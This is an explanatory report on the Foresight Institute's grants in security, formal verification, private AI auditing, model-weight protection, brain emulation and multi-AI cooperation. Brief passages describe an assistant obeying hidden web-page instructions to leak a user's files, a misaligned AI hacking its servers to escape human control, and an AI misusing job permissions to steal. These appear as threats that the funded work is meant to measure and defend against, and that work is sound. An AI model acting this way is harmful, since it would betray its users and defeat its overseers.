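Foresight's security grants have paid for tests of how well AI systems can hack, proofs about an operating system, tools for examining private AI models, and plans to protect AI companies from foreign governments. It also awards a yearly prize for work that makes secure systems easier to use. Foresight has described some of these projects in a sentence or two, but its public list gives only a name and an employer for other grantees, including the computer scientists Mark Miller and Dawn Song.

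### Why patching may not be enough

Most software security work consists of fixing flaws after someone finds them. The developer writes a patch, and users install it, sometimes months later. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one to get in.

AI is making it much faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws, as Miller warned in 2022. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, gives examples. One flaw let an attacker crash any machine running one of the world's best-defended operating systems just by connecting to it. Others, in the Linux kernel, let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine. The Foresight Institute had already argued in its 2025 call for security proposals that "reactive, piecemeal and human-driven" security could not keep up with attackers who use AI.

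One Foresight grant went toward measuring this threat. The researchers planned to test language models automatically on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises were to be "stateful", meaning that the system keeps any changes the model makes. If the model crashes a server or locks an account, it has to deal with the consequences, as a real attacker would. According to Foresight's project description, the tests could help estimate the danger from criminals who use AI and from a misaligned AI that hacks its own servers to escape human control. Foresight also paid for a database of AI security incidents and for courses in which company staff practice attacking and defending AI systems.

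Defenders can use AI too, and when the Foresight Institute launched the nodes program, it asked for AI systems that find flaws, write proofs and strengthen software largely on their own. But a search can miss flaws, and a patch doesn't protect machines whose owners never install it. Foresight therefore also wanted systems that limit the damage from a break-in, and proofs that the most critical software is free of certain kinds of flaw.

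### Object capabilities

Security engineers call the idea behind Miller's capability systems the principle of least authority.

The programmer Norm Hardy showed why it matters with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a folder that held its statistics and also billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, it replaced the bills with the notes. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to do something the person instructing it had no right to do.

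In an object-capability system, typing the name of the billing file would achieve nothing. To let the compiler write to a file, the user has to pass it a reference, which works like an unforgeable key that identifies the file and carries permission to write to it. A user who has no reference to the billing file cannot pass one. The same rule applies inside programs, where one piece of code can use another only if it created that piece or received a reference to it. According to the notes for an interview with Miller on *Paperclips and Pyramids*, a Foresight podcast, he was the main designer of E and Dr. SES, two programming languages that follow this rule.

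AI assistants can easily become confused deputies. Suppose an assistant with access to all of someone's email and files reads a web page containing hidden instructions to send the files to a stranger. If it obeys, it could leak everything, whereas an assistant with access to only the web page and one document could leak only that document. But an assistant with few permissions is less useful, and people who have to approve every permission soon approve everything without reading. Capability systems therefore need interfaces that ordinary people can use well, and Foresight has a separate prize for those.

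### The Norm Hardy Prize

The Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* offers $10,000 a year for work that helps people make wise security decisions, for example by making the secure way to do something the easy way. Foresight announced the prize together with the AI safety grants. Its sponsors were Agoric (Miller's employer) and Protocol Labs (which created Filecoin). Foresight calls today's software "insecurable", meaning that no interface could make it safe. Systems with better foundations are possible, but people will need new kinds of interface to use them securely.

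In *Norm Hardy Prize for usable security*, Miller connects this to voluntary exchange, which he, Duettmann and Peterson want to extend to AIs. People cooperate voluntarily only if they understand what they are agreeing to, and on a computer they have to learn that from the interface.

Miller chose a prize because the entire problem is too large to tackle. He proposed $10,000 a year for five years, plus $5,000 for administration and publicity. That wouldn't pay for much research, but a prize can reward finished work by people the funder had never heard of, whereas a grant requires the funder to guess in advance who will succeed. A prize can also draw other designers' attention to a good idea.

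Miller also suggested measuring success by whether widely used systems adopt the winners' designs. The 2023 winner was Covid Watch, a group that developed a way to warn people of exposure to the virus without tracking them. In January 2026 the Foresight Institute announced the 2025 prize, which went to a security label for smart-home devices. Pardis Emami-Naeini of Duke University developed it with Lorrie Faith Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal of Carnegie Mellon. The label gives shoppers information on a device's security updates, how it checks users' identities and what it does with their data. Foresight credits this research with directly influencing the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a government labeling scheme.

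That influence came before the prize, so it is evidence that the judges chose useful work, not that the prize made a difference. The label is also only loosely related to Miller's original concern, because it helps people choose between devices, most of which still run the kind of software that Foresight calls insecurable.

### Formal verification and seL4

Suppose a program sets aside space for a 100-character password and copies in whatever the user types. It works in every test with ordinary passwords. Then an attacker types 5,000 characters, which spill into neighboring memory and may let the attacker take over the program. Testers cannot try every possible password. Formal verification is a way to prove mathematically that the program never writes past the hundredth character, whatever anyone types. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

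The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that Gernot Heiser's group, Trustworthy Systems, developed in Sydney. A kernel controls every other program's access to memory and the processor, so a flaw in it can expose the whole machine. The group produced the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires. seL4 is also a capability system, and in a 2021 iTnews report, *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, Heiser described it as still the only verified operating system of that kind.

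Trustworthy Systems has also proved a property called integrity, which means an attack on an untrusted part of the system cannot compromise the critical parts. The group has demonstrated its technology on autonomous helicopters. If an attacker broke into a helicopter's camera software, for example, seL4 could keep the attacker away from the flight controls.

These guarantees took a lot of work to prove. The kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, but each line needed around 20 lines of proof. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) puts the work at tens of person-years and notes that developers have to rewrite proofs when they update software. Heiser explains in *At the forefront of cyber security*, an article from his university, UNSW, that nobody can build a whole operating system in 10,000 lines. His solution is to put the rest, such as file storage and networking,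 into separate modules that the kernel protects from one another.

In March 2026 Trustworthy Systems announced that Foresight had funded Heiser and Rob Sison to connect proofs about these outside components to the specifications of seL4. A proof about a networking module, for example, relies on assumptions about the kernel, such as that it delivers messages unchanged. If the kernel behaves even slightly differently, the proof may not apply to the real system, even though the module's and the kernel's proofs are each correct. Connecting them means showing that the module proof's assumptions all follow from the kernel's specification. The work is part of a larger project, PISTIs-V, to verify an entire operating system called LionsOS.

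The group had announced no results from the grant by late May, less than three months after it announced the award. Foresight had good reason to think this work was short of support, because CSIRO, the Australian science agency, disbanded the group in 2021, calling the technology mature and well supported elsewhere. The group then moved back to the University of New South Wales. The project is also unusually suitable for a small grant because it builds on years of work that others have paid for.

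Foresight gave a grant to Dawn Song of the University of California, who works on a related problem. Schmidt Sciences, a large science philanthropy, funds her project, which its *Fellows Community* describes as building AI tools that write both code and formal statements of the security properties the code should have. Foresight has not said whether its own grant was for similar work.

### Cryptography and private data

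Cryptography can help people work with the same data even when they don't trust each other. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients, in total, reacted badly to a drug, but none will reveal its own number. The first hospital has 40 cases. It splits this into three numbers that add up to 40, such as 100, −75 and 15, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other hospitals do the same with their own counts. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total number of cases, but no hospital has shown its count to anyone.

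This is a simple form of multi-party computation. Practical systems do the arithmetic on a fixed range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so each piece looks completely random. Mayank Varia of Boston University, a Foresight grantee, specializes in such methods. Another grantee, Georgios Kaissis, has led a group that develops ways to train medical AI without exposing patients' data, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Reliable AI*. Foresight names both but doesn't describe their grants.

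A different tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone check that a computation is correct without repeating it or seeing the private data. For example, customers might want to be sure that a company hasn't secretly replaced an AI model that a regulator approved. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model and attach a proof to each answer that the model with this fingerprint produced it. Customers could check the proof without seeing the model. To make a proof, the company expresses the computation as equations and answers random checks that a false result would almost certainly fail. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as still too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

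For now, a more practical option is a secure enclave, a part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look inside. The enclave runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. This is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof, because users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip may have flaws.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, uses enclaves to help outsiders test AI models. A government might have questions about biological weapons that it doesn't want an AI company to see, and the company won't hand over its model. If both put their material into an enclave, the test can run there and only the score needs to be revealed. Foresight's grant supported OpenMined's work with the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to set up technical infrastructure for this kind of research. OpenMined had announced the partnership in 2023, when the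 British government was creating the institute.

This was a useful project, but Foresight was not its only backer. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined to use its software and secure enclaves in evaluations of advanced models. That is more than seven times what Foresight gave to all its grantees in 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, and had already supported OpenMined in September 2023, a month after Foresight opened its first call. Foresight's money may still have arrived at a helpful moment, but effective-altruist funders were also supporting this area.

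Foresight funded Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich to define threat models (precise statements of what an attacker knows and can do) for cryptography that protects AI. One application was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in an AI's output so that people can recognize the output later. A watermark might be secure against someone who sees only the text but useless against someone who can also use the detector. That person can change a few words at a time until the detector no longer finds the pattern. The researchers expected to find new attacks on many existing schemes, because the schemes' designers had not thought carefully enough about what attackers could do.

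It's hard to tell which findings Foresight paid for. Tramèr's CV lists six grants from 2024, including one from Foresight and one from Open Philanthropy. The Foresight grant may have funded some extra work or covered a small part of what the group would have done anyway.

### Protecting AI companies from governments

In 2026 Foresight also funded the Security Level 5 Task Force, which aims to prevent foreign governments from stealing advanced AI. The name comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the report listed 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states,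 and no AI company currently meets it.

Foresight gave a grant to Lisa Thiergart, who leads a group that aims to make leading AI companies more likely to be able to resist government attacks by 2028. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the work includes writing standards, building prototypes and advising AI companies. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart* reports that the effort has since brought together more than 100 specialists, published a first standard and begun work on mock data centers with AI companies.

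The standard concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialized hardware. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model will be too late to redesign the building that houses it. Companies may need help from governments to meet some of the requirements. Publishing the standard is progress, but its effect depends on whether companies accept the expense and inconvenience of following it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that unless something changes, companies probably won't reach Level 5 before AI can automate much of AI research.

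This grant partly conflicts with Foresight's worries about concentrated power. If nobody can steal a model, its owner has complete control over who uses it. Foresight evidently considers theft by a hostile government worse, and that seems right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The program therefore pays both to help AI companies guard their models and to give people AI hardware of their own.

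### Objections to the security approach

A proof covers only what its specification covers. The password program could be safe from long passwords and still accept a wrong one, and no proof about software will prevent an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Even seL4's proofs don't rule out timing channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from how long the computer takes to do something. The Spectre attacks, which affected most modern processors, used timing channels to leak data. Drivers, the programs that operate devices such as network cards, are another problem. Their developers often rely on manufacturers' datasheets, which can be wrong, so a proof based on one may not hold for the real device. Trustworthy Systems is working on both timing channels and drivers.

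*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed proof system can verify every case in which an AI follows a policy, because some cases contain too much information for the system to handle. The paper recommends certifying individual cases instead. For example, a company could require an AI to supply a safety proof with each program it writes, and engineers could reject any program without one. The company would not have to prove that the AI always writes safe programs, which makes the limit less important in practice.

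The objection about cost has become much weaker. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, predicted that AI would make it increasingly routine to build systems with proofs of safety. AI systems can now write long proofs, which greatly reduces the expert labor that made seL4 expensive. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof checker rejects any faulty step. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program responded to AI's rapid progress by shifting its focus to formal methods for cybersecurity.

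ARIA now wants fleets of AI agents to produce verified software. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The test involved programming, not proof, but it suggests that replacing insecure software could become far cheaper. People still have to decide what the software should do and, if an AI also writes the specification, check that it matches what they want, because a correct proof of the wrong specification gives false confidence.

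Cheaper software won't replace old systems by itself. A power company has to test a new control system, shut down equipment to install it and satisfy its regulators. According to the program for the 2026 summit of seL4 users and developers, there is still resistance in certification schemes and public policy to making formal verification mandatory. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a newsletter from early 2026, suggests a quicker approach for open-source software. It urges readers to have AI agents strengthen their own copies of important programs, measure the improvement, and offer the best changes to the maintainers of the originals. This could help many users at once, since other software depends on these programs, but they would still have to install the updates.

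The most serious problem is that secure computers do not give an AI good goals. An AI that manages a company's money can steal it using the permissions it needs for its job, and no one can yet write a formal specification that rules out manipulating people. Foresight's page on the Level 5 grant claims only that better security could contain an AI that is slipping out of control and so "buy time" for alignment research. That is a good reason to fund security, but the value of the extra time depends on somebody using it well, and Foresight has left most alignment research to other funders.

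## Why does it fund brain research as AI safety?

Foresight funds brain research because it hopes to get AI that resembles people, and to help people keep up with other AI. Its funding calls combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a computer copy of a human brain might have human values because it would work the way the original does. The second is that devices connecting brains to computers might help people understand and supervise advanced AI. The third is that training AI models on brain recordings might make them behave in ways that suit people better.

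Copying a human brain is by far the hardest of these. Scientists have mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, and in March 2026 a company used such a map to make a simulated fly walk and groom itself. But in the largest detailed sample of human brain, scientists had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons by late 2025.

### What Foresight hopes to gain

Nobody knows how to write down human values precisely enough to program them into a computer. Whole brain emulation would avoid this problem by copying a person who already has them. On Manifund, the Foresight Institute suggested that an emulation may be human-aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". Emulated scientists could then work on AI safety, and might give humanity a way to compete with other AI. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* adds that an emulation could be more interpretable than other AI, meaning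 that people could more easily understand why it acts as it does.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a computer, sends signals into the brain, or both. In January 2025, the Foresight Institute asked for BCIs that improve thinking or help people work with AGI. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reported that more than half a dozen companies were already seeking regulatory clearance for implants in the United States. But restoring a lost ability is very different from making a healthy person think better, and a faster connection to a computer doesn't make the user think faster. Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, warned at the workshop that people could face risks from AI even with direct connections to it. Participants also noted that smarter people might build unsafe AI sooner.

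The claim about brain data is easier to test. Suppose researchers record the brain activity of people reading stories in which someone gets hurt. They then train a language model on the same stories and reward it when its internal activity resembles the readers'. They hope the model will learn to reason about harm more as people do. In its 2025 call, *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, the Foresight Institute says neuroscience-informed models "already show benefits for robustness and alignment", but it cites no studies.

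The great advantage of this method is that researchers can try it on existing AI. Its weakness is that a model could represent a story as people do without caring what happens to anyone in it. People can also understand suffering and cause it anyway, and participants in the 2024 workshop worried about an AI that understood feelings but didn't share them. Foresight has funded a related experiment on "self-other overlap", which tests whether an AI deceives people less if it represents itself and others in similar ways.

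### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal processes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it doesn't.

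To make an emulation, researchers would first record a living animal's brain activity. After the animal died, they would preserve its brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. Researchers would then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, use the recordings to set the values in the equations, and run the model in a simulated or robotic body. If the model behaved differently from the animal, they would know that something was missing.

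Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far each step had progressed in 2025:

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Wiring map | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | About half | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading underway | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
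| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 1 million, or 1% of the brain | One cubic millimeter, about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | Tiny areas, in patients | One cubic millimeter, 104 neurons fully proofread | Tests of computing capacity |

Recording may be the hardest step to scale up. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can't image deep into a mammal's brain, and electrodes reach only a small fraction of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain a severe obstacle for the foreseeable future. Mapping a dead brain is easier, because researchers can take as long as they need.

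Mapping has also become much cheaper. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons: $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion to pay people to correct the tracing. AI has since become much better at tracing. For samples of about a cubic millimeter, Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that correcting it costs about as much as imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of their report, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. Even at that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $86 billion.

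A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, or how its connections change as the animal learns. Scientists published the worm's connectome in 1986 and still can't faithfully emulate its 302 neurons. One reason may be that neurons also influence each other through chemicals that travel outside synapses. In Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Barry Bentley reported that synapses connect only about 1% of the worm neuron pairs whose activity is correlated.

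Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, gave the fly demonstration in March 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Eon's model had 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and made a simulated body walk and groom with 91% behavioral accuracy. That is striking for a model built from a wiring map, but walking and grooming are a small part of what a fly does, and a single percentage is little evidence of how the model would handle a new situation. The model also has no rules for changing its synapses, so it can't form memories. A newer map of a male fly, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers about 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, and should allow more complete models.

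Researchers mainly lack data about how real brains work. Computing power is less of an obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and did not copy anyone's brain.

### Lo-fi emulation

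Foresight also funds lo-fi emulation, the cheaper approach of training an AI model to predict an animal's behavior instead of copying its neurons. At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed filming a mouse throughout its life and training a neural network to behave like it. The group would then give the virtual and real mice new tasks and compare their reactions. Finally, it would map the real mouse's brain to check whether the model worked in an equivalent way. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million. The following year, Foresight announced plans for a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse brain.

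A lo-fi emulation is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, and this undermines the safety argument. An emulation is supposed to have human values because it copies whatever produces them in a brain. A model that has learned only to predict behavior may act kindly in every situation it was trained on and cause serious harm in a new one, a problem alignment researchers already have with ordinary AI. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons describes language models as brain simulators "in a sense", since they reproduce some human behavior with a different architecture.

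Brain recordings might help because they contain information about how the animal reached its decision as well as what it did. Supporters also say that researchers could modify lo-fi models with ordinary AI tools and might finish them before AGI arrives. In its 2025 call, Foresight preferred such "pragmatic, functional approaches" to costly long-term research, but its 2026 call is open to both detailed and lo-fi work.

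Larger institutions are now interested in data-driven brain models too. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a new initiative plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Doubts remain about whether the project is feasible or would be useful.

### What the grants paid for

The Foresight Institute's list of past grantees includes Ed Boyden, Konrad Kording, Talmo Pereira of the Salk Institute, Eva Dyer of the University of Pennsylvania and Blake Richards of the research institute Mila. The list does not include the purpose of their grants. Elsewhere, Foresight describes projects without naming the recipients.

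One of these was seed funding for a much larger project to work out how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. The scientists aim to control each neuron and measure the effects, because recordings alone can be misleading. If two neurons are always active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Switching on one neuron at a time would help distinguish these cases. The worm's wiring map lacks this kind of data, and *C. elegans* is small enough to make the attempt realistic. But the grant will achieve little unless somebody pays for the rest of the project.

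Foresight also funded Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a research organization that wants to map whole mammalian brains. E11 Bio (2024) attributed more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to human proofreading. Its solution, PRISM, labels neurons with molecular barcodes and is designed to let the brain "proofread itself". If the software loses track of a thin fiber, it can look for a fragment with the same barcode farther on and join the two.

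According to Zanichelli and colleagues, barcoding has worked in proof-of-concept experiments but not across a whole mammalian brain. Better tracing software might solve much of the same problem without barcodes. Foresight's descriptions of past projects mention a protocol for mapping brains with light microscopes but don't specify whether this was Payne's.

Logan Collins of Washington University received a grant for a faster way to image brain tissue. Collins wants to swell the tissue with a gel so that small details are easier to see, then image it with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. In 2023 Collins estimated that a single specialized X-ray station could image a human brain in about a year. By the 2024 workshop, Collins and colleagues had written a paper comparing imaging methods and were starting with small tissue samples. If the method works, researchers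 will still have to trace the neurons in the images.

Catalin Mitelut, of New York University and the University of Basel, received a grant for lo-fi emulation. Mitelut models rodent behavior and proposed a "Turing test" for copies of animals, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a person. The work includes a search for adversarial attacks, inputs that make the model fail, which are a good way to check whether a copy resembles the animal only under ordinary conditions.

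The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the clearest example of a finished project. The Foresight Institute said in its November 2025 newsletter that it had funded the report. The project's web page also lists Fieldcrest Ventures and MxSchons GmbH as funders. Work began in November 2024, and the final version came out in January 2026.

The report is not a neutral source. Philip Shiu, one of its authors, represented Eon Systems at the 2024 workshop, and Foresight's grantee list shows Schons with the same affiliation. But the report describes the obstacles frankly, and the skeptical LessWrong essay calls it "by far the best source" on the subject. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so even small grants could make a noticeable difference to the field.

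### The workshops

Foresight has held brain emulation workshops since May 2023, when about thirty researchers met near Oxford. Duettmann chaired that meeting with Anders Sandberg, co-author of a 2008 roadmap for the field. They wrote that emulation could help with AI safety only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and faster progress would not create other serious risks.

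Participants disagreed widely about the timing. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. A group that wanted to include the brain's non-neuronal cells expected a complete model to take 50 years. Meanwhile, Lisa Thiergart, who later led the Security Level 5 work, had cut her estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five.

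About sixty people attended the 2024 workshop in Berkeley, and Rao recorded their estimates for several approaches:

| Approach | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed human emulation | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Lo-fi mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| BCIs that enhance people | More than $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| AI with humanlike social traits | $1 million to start | 3 years |

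These were rough guesses, and not everyone agreed with them. The working group on lo-fi emulation separately estimated that comprehensive models of people would take 20 years. The estimate of $2–4 billion for a detailed human emulation looks far too low unless AI makes tracing and proofreading almost free. The group on human enhancement also considered editing the genes of embryos, and thought the first baby could be born within five years for less than $100 million. It would then take about two more decades for that child to become an AI safety researcher.

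Foresight had hoped to publish an updated roadmap by the 2024 meeting, but participants there were still planning it. The 2025 report, by a different team, did much of what the participants wanted. Foresight held another workshop in October 2025. It had planned to invite 60 people, whose projects could compete for its grants.

### Would emulation come in time?

AGI will probably arrive before anyone can emulate a person. The skeptical essay on LessWrong predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Advanced AI could then do much of the remaining research, but people or robots would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice and scan a human brain. The essay's estimate for this work is at least six months, and more likely over a year, and other AI would have advanced further by then.

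Emulations would also be very expensive to run. On the essay's central estimate, one emulated person would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, at $40,000 an hour, and would think at one to five times human speed. Hiring the original person would cost far less. Emulations could still matter if governments stopped AI development for long enough to build them, but the author gives about a 1% chance that this happens and emulations are useful. An extra $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about a week. These figures are guesses, and the author used an AI model to help calculate them, but the objection holds even if some of them are wrong by a factor of ten.

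Defenders can reply that AI is already making brain maps cheaper, and that partial results could be useful long before a complete emulation exists. At the 2024 workshop, Payne argued that maps of the circuits behind social instincts could help researchers design safer AI, perhaps within a decade. This argument justifies Foresight's small grants better than the prospect of emulated scientists does. Research on brain data and lo-fi models is also more likely to finish in time. Foresight itself conceded in 2023 that its chosen areas might not matter for AI safety, and that seems most likely to be true of human emulation.

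But partial results could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, because AI developers could copy the brain's useful tricks long before anyone could copy a whole person. Participants in the 2023 workshop had the same worry. One reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees, but its author considers whole-brain wiring maps beneficial. The LessWrong essay estimates that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day. If so, Foresight's grants are too small either to do much harm in this way or to bring human emulation much closer.

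### Would a copied mind be safe?

A copied mind may not stay humane, or even sane. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel, so small errors in simulating how synapses change could alter an emulation's personality. The essay warns that an emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane". It also questions whether an emulation would be easier to understand than a language model, because researchers can already examine language models in detail.

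Even a perfect copy would live in strange circumstances. It might be able to duplicate itself, and the copies that spread fastest could outnumber the rest, whatever their values. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford raised this problem at the 2024 workshop but argued that people could shape the environment so that cooperation is rewarded. The economist Robin Hanson has described a world of cheap emulations in which most are copies of the most productive people and work long hours for subsistence wages. A copy of a decent person would still be a more familiar starting point than a new kind of AI, provided that the copy is accurate and someone can be trusted to choose whom to copy.

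Emulations would also need protection from people. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses the conflict between preventing AI from harming humanity and treating it ethically if it deserves moral consideration. Developers routinely edit AI systems, run many copies and shut them down. Doing this to an emulated person could amount to experimenting on someone or killing them. Current methods of mapping a brain in enough detail destroy it, so the first volunteers would have to die before anyone knew whether their copies worked.

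The philosopher Robert Long told the 2023 workshop that detailed emulations are relatively easy to judge, because they resemble people so closely that we should probably consider them conscious. Lo-fi models are harder, since they may act like a suffering animal without sharing much of its brain's structure. Participants wanted standards for recognizing sentience in such systems, but none of the criteria in Foresight's 2026 call covers how applicants would avoid creating something that can suffer.

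## What has it funded on cooperation among many AIs, and on forecasting?

Foresight has funded research on collusion between AIs, voting methods that protect minorities, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, and AI forecasting. The clearest results are two mathematical papers on combining people's conflicting preferences, from Ariel Procaccia's group at Harvard. Foresight has described most of the other projects in a sentence or two, or has given only the grantee's name.

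The grants reflect a belief that many AIs limiting one another's power would be safer than one dominant AI. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann defend this belief in *Gaming the Future*. They make a good case against trying to build a single AI that rules everything, but they have a weaker answer to the worry that people could slowly lose their influence even if no AI seizes power.

### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

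Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* is a book about how civilization can cooperate and defend itself better, and keep doing both as AI improves. In an updated online version, Duettmann (2024) offered the book as context for the AI grants.

The three authors prefer voluntary exchange because they doubt that anyone can work out the right goals and build them into one AI. They call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one participant better off and nobody worse off. Voluntary deals tend to have this effect, but two people can make a deal that harms a third.

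Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, uses the idea of a Schelling point to explain why a powerful participant would stick to voluntary deals. A Schelling point is an obvious solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. Two countries may accept a river as their border, even if both would like more land, because the alternative is a destructive war. Neither American party thinks the US Constitution is ideal, but both fear what a convention to rewrite it might produce. A rule against force can last for the same reason, since anyone who weakens it to cheat once also makes it easier for everyone else to cheat.

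This works only while every participant is small compared with the rest. If one AI, company or government could defeat all the others together, it would no longer need the rule. The authors therefore want power to stay divided and coalitions to form against anyone who starts to get too strong.

The book's AI chapter, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, takes the US Constitution as a model. The framers did not expect to find perfect rulers, so they gave each official limited powers and set up institutions that could block one another, accepting slower government in return for protection against tyranny. The chapter proposes that AIs should likewise have limited permissions and check each other. If no system is trusted with everything, a flaw in one system's goals is less likely to be fatal.

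A plan for a single dominant AI could also provoke rivals to attack first, a danger that came up at Foresight's 2017 meeting. According to the book, this could happen even if such an AI is impossible to build, as long as rivals believe it can be built. This is the book's best argument because it applies no matter how good the AI's goals would be.

### Why promises need enforcement

Suppose Alice's company has useful data and Bob's has useful software. They could each make $3 million by sharing. But if only one shares, the other can take what it needs and make $5 million, while the one that shared loses $1 million. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

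| | Bob shares | Bob withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice shares | Alice 3, Bob 3 | Alice −1, Bob 5 |
| Alice withholds | Alice 5, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Bob shares, Alice makes more by withholding ($5 million instead of $3 million). If Bob withholds, she also does better by withholding ($0 instead of a $1 million loss). Bob is in the same position, so both withhold and get nothing. Mutual sharing would be a Pareto improvement, since each would gain $3 million, but neither can trust the other to share.

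A contract can fix this. Suppose it requires anyone who withholds to pay the other $4 million. If Bob shares, Alice gets $3 million by sharing but only $1 million by withholding. If Bob withholds, she gets $3 million by sharing (the $4 million payment minus her $1 million loss) and nothing by withholding, because the two payments cancel out. Sharing is now better for each of them whatever the other does. Any penalty above $2 million would have this effect, provided somebody enforces it.

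Enforcing agreements through courts is slow and expensive. The hope in the paper is that AI agents could do it better, by finding partners, negotiating terms and carrying out agreements automatically. In one example, Alice and Bob each have an agent whose code the other can inspect. Alice's agent will send her contribution if Bob's arrives by Friday, and Bob's agent will send his within an hour of receiving hers. If the agents followed these instructions literally, neither would send anything, because each would be waiting for the other. A trusted program could hold both contributions and release them together, or each agent could act on a proof of what the other will do. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied agents that act on such proofs, which may cooperate where people normally would not.

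Proving what a large neural network will do is much harder than proving what a short program will do, so this may not work soon for the most capable AIs. Better enforcement also helps people make harmful agreements. If Alice and Bob sell the same product, they could use the same $4 million penalty to keep their prices high, and both would profit at their customers' expense.

### Boundaries, human control and insurance

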